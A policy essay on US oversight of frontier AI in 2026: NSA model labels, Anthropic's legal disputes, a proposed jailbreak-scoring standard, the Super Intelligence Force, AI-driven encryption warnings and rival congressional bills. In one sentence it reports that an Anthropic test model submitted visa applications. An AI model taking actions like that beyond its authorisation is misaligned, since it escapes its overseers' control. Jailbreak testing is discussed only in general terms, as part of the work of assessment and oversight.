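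A week later the government told the appeals court in Washington that Lin's ruling did not affect the case there because the two designations rested on different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Later in September the court upheld the designation it was reviewing.

The rulings conflict partly because the laws differed and partly because the judges focused on different things. Lin asked why officials had acted, while the Washington judges, when they refused the suspension in April, had weighed the harm to Anthropic against the military's need for AI. The risk the government described is real for any supplier that can switch off its software. But the NSA kept using Anthropic's most powerful model, which weakens that risk as a reason for singling out the company.

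Lin could examine the officials' motives because they had attacked Anthropic in public. If the NSA's director wrongly labelled a model and said nothing, a judge would have much less to examine. The developer would also have to show that the label had harmed it, which might be difficult because the order attaches no penalty to the label. A company that suffered a ban like the one in June would have a stronger case, but Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, whereas its lawsuit against the Pentagon took more than five months to reach a ruling.

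### Who could check the test?

The best argument for keeping a benchmark secret is that realistic tests may use real targets. When Mythos found flaws in classified networks, the results were a list of ways into those networks. The NSA can't publish tests like these, and few outsiders could run them. The NSA can still explain a result privately to the developer, as the June order permits.

This defence covers the test material and detailed results, but not the framework, which is unclassified, or the number of models the NSA has labelled. It also doesn't rebut the objection that secrecy leaves mistakes uncorrected. Anthropic could challenge the government in the dispute over Fable 5 because the company eventually saw Amazon's report and could repeat the experiment on other models. A developer whose model fails a classified test may not know which experiment to repeat.

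Outside assessors could do some of this checking, as the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. Two days before the directive, Amodei called for mandatory testing "by a qualified third party". In June the government relied on Amazon as a kind of outside assessor, although Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Amazon's findings may have been sound, but an official system would need rules against such conflicts of interest, and its assessors should not depend on the developers or the NSA for their next contract.

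They would also need a common standard. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale is sensible, but the companies writing it would benefit from low scores, so CAISI or a foreign institute should be able to change it.

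Assessors with security clearances could also see the classified benchmark. They could check that the NSA applies the same threshold to every company and that a model it labels dangerous can do more than models already on sale. They could report to the intelligence committees and publish a short conclusion. As with the five-person panel proposed for cryptography papers in 1980, the developer would still have to trust people who had seen the evidence. The citizenship rule would also exclude many experts, though those experts could still test released models.

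Emergencies are harder, because a government that really had found a dangerous jailbreak could not wait a month for a report. It could be allowed to restrict the model immediately, with the restriction lapsing after, say, seven days unless independent assessors had examined the evidence. Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to show his evidence to assessors outside the administration by 19 June to keep the restriction in force.

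## The intelligence director's task force and the encryption warnings, October to December 2026

In late September 2026, President Donald Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed a voluntary accord that let the industry largely police itself. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. By December Clayton was helping to calm public alarm about encryption, because AI companies had told the government of weaknesses in the mathematics that protects much of the internet.

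### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump named the group the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Some government documents now use "SI" instead of "AI". The group's other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News. Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

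The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the plans. The president's science advisers will report on the risks in cybersecurity, biology and controlling the models. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents.

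The White House says the task force's members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force is concentrating on what it can do under existing law. But in the same week as the meeting, its members warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Trump calls the September accord "morally binding", which implies that nobody can enforce it in court.

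### Clayton's borrowed powers

As intelligence director, Clayton has almost no legal power over AI companies. The law that created his post lets him set intelligence priorities, shape budgets and lay down standards for analysis, but not license a model, fine a developer or order a company to stop its research. Congress has long been wary of giving spy chiefs such powers. When it created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police powers and internal security functions.

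Clayton's colleagues have more power over companies than he does. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often treated breaking a public promise, such as a privacy policy, as deception. Ferguson could try the same argument against a company that broke the accord, although he would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers. Michael can influence Pentagon contracts. Outside the group's leadership, the Commerce Department can require an export licence, as it did for two Anthropic models in June. A company has to consider these powers when it gets a polite request from Clayton.

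An intelligence director has some advantages as chair. Clayton oversees the NSA and can read secret reports about foreign spies in American laboratories. Congress can also question him more easily than it could question a White House adviser, because the Senate confirms intelligence directors and committees expect them to testify. He also has experience regulating companies as a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Gold found that reviews of his work in Washington were mostly positive.

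His two jobs conflict, however. Clayton is responsible for estimates of China's progress in AI, and he now also recommends policies that depend on them. By law, the estimates must be independent of political considerations. An analyst who thinks China is further behind than expected might have to undercut a plan her own director supports. Secretary of State George Shultz described a similar problem in 1987, when he told the committees investigating the Iran-Contra affair that the CIA had given President Ronald Reagan bad information about Iran partly because it was too involved in the policy. Trump could reduce the risk by having another official approve estimates of foreign AI while Clayton chairs the task force.

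The public may also find it hard to learn what the force does. The law that makes federal advisory committees meet in public does not cover groups made up entirely of government officials. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to a task force on regulation that George H. W. Bush had led as vice president, because it had no substantial power independent of the president. The White House could make the same argument about the Super Intelligence Force. People could still request documents from the members' agencies, but Clayton's office can withhold anything properly classified.

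### How the encryption warnings came out

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers usually agree on a secret key by a method that relies on a hard mathematical problem. In RSA, the problem is to find which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Elliptic-curve systems use a different problem. A powerful quantum computer could solve both, so in 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, published "post-quantum" replacements based on other mathematics. Many organisations had planned to take years to switch.

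VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began privately telling the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testers, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This gave the government another reason to hurry. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies agreed.

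None of this was public when, on 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. The attack was separate from the discoveries the companies had reported privately, but many people confused them. Rumours were already spreading that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption.

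On 2 December the NSA (2026) told the operators of classified and military systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the companies or the systems. The agency, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a joint statement on the NSA's website that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance told operators to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly supported the faster switch that day. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer quoted in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (2026), called such a warning "quite rare".

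People outside the agencies struggled to judge how serious the threat was. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to switch encryption methods quickly. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and could not give details, but told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) includes his remarks, along with confirmation from British officials that there was an undisclosed discovery. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared, so anyone who knew about the warning in advance could have profited from it.

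NIST posted one statement, late on 3 December, which named no algorithms, although Congress had made it responsible for civilian standards after an earlier dispute with the NSA. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) complained that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, had become the most useful source of technical information. He understood that the outside experts who knew more were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to the most important event in their field if they spoke.

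On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, and the companies planned to finish switching their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Clayton issued a statement the same day urging the companies to act responsibly "as they committed" in the White House accord. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) cited an unnamed official who told them that people did not need to hoard food.

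### Was it right to wait?

The weaknesses mattered before anyone could exploit them, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca devised a simple test for this danger, which adds the number of years that information must stay secret to the number of years an organisation needs to change its encryption. If the total is greater than the number of years until an enemy can break the old encryption, some of the information will come out too soon.

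Suppose a hospital must keep each record secret for ten years and needs three years to switch to new encryption, and an enemy will be able to break the old encryption in eight years. All the records the enemy intercepts during the switch will still be sensitive when it becomes able to read them. If a warning persuades the hospital to switch in one year, the hospital exposes one year of records instead of three. If AI companies pause their research and this delays the enemy by a year, the enemy can still read all three years of records, but a year later. The pause achieves nothing if the enemy makes the discovery independently.

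On these invented figures, a warning helps more than a pause, and a secret pause helps least, because the hospital doesn't know that it should use the extra time. The government knew of the companies' progress for months before it warned the public. Officials had some good reasons to wait. They needed to check the findings and write usable instructions, and a vague early warning could have told foreign mathematicians where to look. Organisations also already had advice to prepare for quantum computers. According to VandeHei, the NSA then acted sooner than even the companies expected, which counts against any suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own spying. But the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot judge whether the delay was too long.

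### What the NSA has confirmed

The NSA has confirmed that AI companies disclosed discoveries about encryption. On 8 December the agency denied that it was slowing AI, Barrett reported. It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The denial and VandeHei's report of such a request could both be true. He attributed the request to the administration, so another office may have made it, and officials might not regard a pause in one branch of mathematics as slowing AI.

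The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a request either. It does cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests that someone had proposed slowing down. Whatever officials asked for, it did not stop all such work from being published, since Anthropic released its lattice paper on 30 November.

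In the same article of 6 December, VandeHei wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones. He named no source, model or date for this claim, which is his most serious and least supported. He may have spoken to people at the three companies, since he reported that all of them welcomed the NSA's encryption guidelines, but a reader cannot tell whether the claim about models came from a company, an official or a competitor.

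"Several" could include Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic withdrew in June during a public dispute with the Commerce Department. "Rejected" could mean that officials persuaded a company to delay a release, or only that they declined to use a model themselves. The NSA has not publicly confirmed rejecting any model.

### Quiet protection or secret regulation?

VandeHei said the NSA's work was "like a secret regulatory regime" but concluded that it seemed to be "smart, proactive thinking", and there is a case for each view.

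People who believe the agencies are quietly protecting the public can cite the encryption affair. The companies brought their findings to the NSA, the agency with the most expertise in breaking codes. It understood them, warned the public and published instructions, and nobody appears to have leaked the methods. A civilian regulator would have needed the NSA's help anyway, and a public hearing on an unfinished attack could have helped foreign spies. The companies supported the outcome. If officials also stopped one or two dangerous models, they may have prevented harm that the public will never hear about.

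The case against the NSA's role is that a company or citizen could do little if the agency were wrong. Executive Order 14409 created no power to approve releases, so a developer whose model officials "reject" has no published standard to meet, no right to an explanation and nobody to appeal to. A company that pauses its research while a rival carries on may lose its lead without knowing why the rival was treated differently. Officials could also favour a company that supports the president.

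The law gives companies some protection against pressure. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private parties but may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. A company could use this ruling if officials threatened its contracts to stop it from publishing a mathematical result. The ruling would be less useful against a request to stop private experiments, which may not count as speech. The company would also have to be willing to sue a customer. In the late 1970s the NSA had to deal with scattered academics who complained to newspapers, whereas now it can make a private request to a handful of companies that all need its goodwill.

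The evidence favours the first view on encryption and, if VandeHei is right, the second on models. Officials kept the details of the encryption weaknesses secret but eventually told people the weaknesses existed and what to do about them. Nobody has announced that the government turns models down. Voters can't debate such a practice, and Congress can't limit it, if they don't know it exists.

The government could disclose the practice without revealing any code-breaking method. Since 2015 the law has let companies publish the number of secret national security demands they receive in bands such as 0 to 499. A few requests about AI would not show up in a band that wide, so the NSA or the companies would have to publish exact numbers, perhaps after a six-month delay. Officials could also put each request in writing, with the legal basis and an end date, so that companies would know whether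 they were free to refuse.

### What Congress has done so far

The intelligence committees paid attention to AI in 2026, but they held most of their open hearings before these events. The Senate committee questioned Clayton at his confirmation hearing on 15 July, almost three months before Trump gave him the AI job. The House committee's hearing that month was about foreign spies in American laboratories. Members may have asked about the encryption findings in private.

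The intelligence committees might also have to argue for their right to know. The law entitles them to information about intelligence activities, but the NSA could say that testing an American company's model is cybersecurity work. The committees could reply that they oversee the whole agency. The armed services committees have a claim too, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department. An official who wanted to avoid questions could exploit the overlap.

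Congress passed its intelligence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year in December 2025, as part of the annual defence law. The act requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft, but it predates the June order and so sets no limits on the NSA's power to label models. An authorisation bill is still the simplest place for Congress to add limits. It could require the NSA to tell the committees within, say, 48 hours whenever it labels a model or asks a company to delay one. The Pentagon already has to report sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours.

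### Three plans for a civilian regulator

Members of Congress have also proposed more ambitious changes. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far the regulator could go:

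- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against third parties.

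Even without special safeguards, a new Commerce regulator would differ from the present arrangement because the Administrative Procedure Act would apply unless Congress exempted it. The act lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions and normally requires an agency to give brief reasons when it refuses a written application. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the act, so the Commerce Department had much more freedom when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Moving AI policy to a civilian department achieves little if the department can use the same exemption.

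The table compares who would be accountable for a decision to restrict a model. For the three proposals, it assumes that ordinary administrative law applies.

| Arrangement | Who decides? | Who must be told? | Who can stop it? | Who finds out later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | NSA director on labels; commerce secretary on export licences; unclear for informal requests | Developer, "as appropriate" for test results; intelligence committees, if it counts as an intelligence activity | President; Congress by law or by denying money; courts, mainly on constitutional grounds | Inspectors general and committees; the public if a company or a leaker reveals it |
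| FRONTIER Act | Commerce regulator, without binding federal safety standards | Developer of a blocked model | Courts, as well as president and Congress | Commerce's inspector general, committees, and people who request records |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce regulator, before release | Developer, with brief reasons for a refusal | Same as FRONTIER | Same as FRONTIER |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce regulator, using evaluators inside companies | Developer | Same as FRONTIER | Same as FRONTIER; people harmed by a model may also get documents by suing |

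The MONITOR Act would make refusals the easiest to contest, because a developer would have applied and received a decision. It would also let the government delay every advanced model, including harmless ones. The FRONTIER Act would burden developers less, but a regulator with no binding standards might find it harder to show a judge why it had blocked one model and allowed another.

None of these plans removes the problem of secret evidence. The new regulator would probably ask the NSA how well a model could hack or break codes, and the answer might be classified. A similar problem arose in 2012, when President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. An AI developer could claim the same right after a formal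 order, but the unclassified evidence might contain very little. Congress could let lawyers or technical experts with security clearances examine the classified evidence on the developer's behalf.

The encryption affair began with research on unreleased models, so a rule requiring approval before release would not by itself have covered it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators might have seen the work inside the companies and could have given the government a second opinion on whether to pause it. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028, about two years after the companies first took their findings to the NSA.
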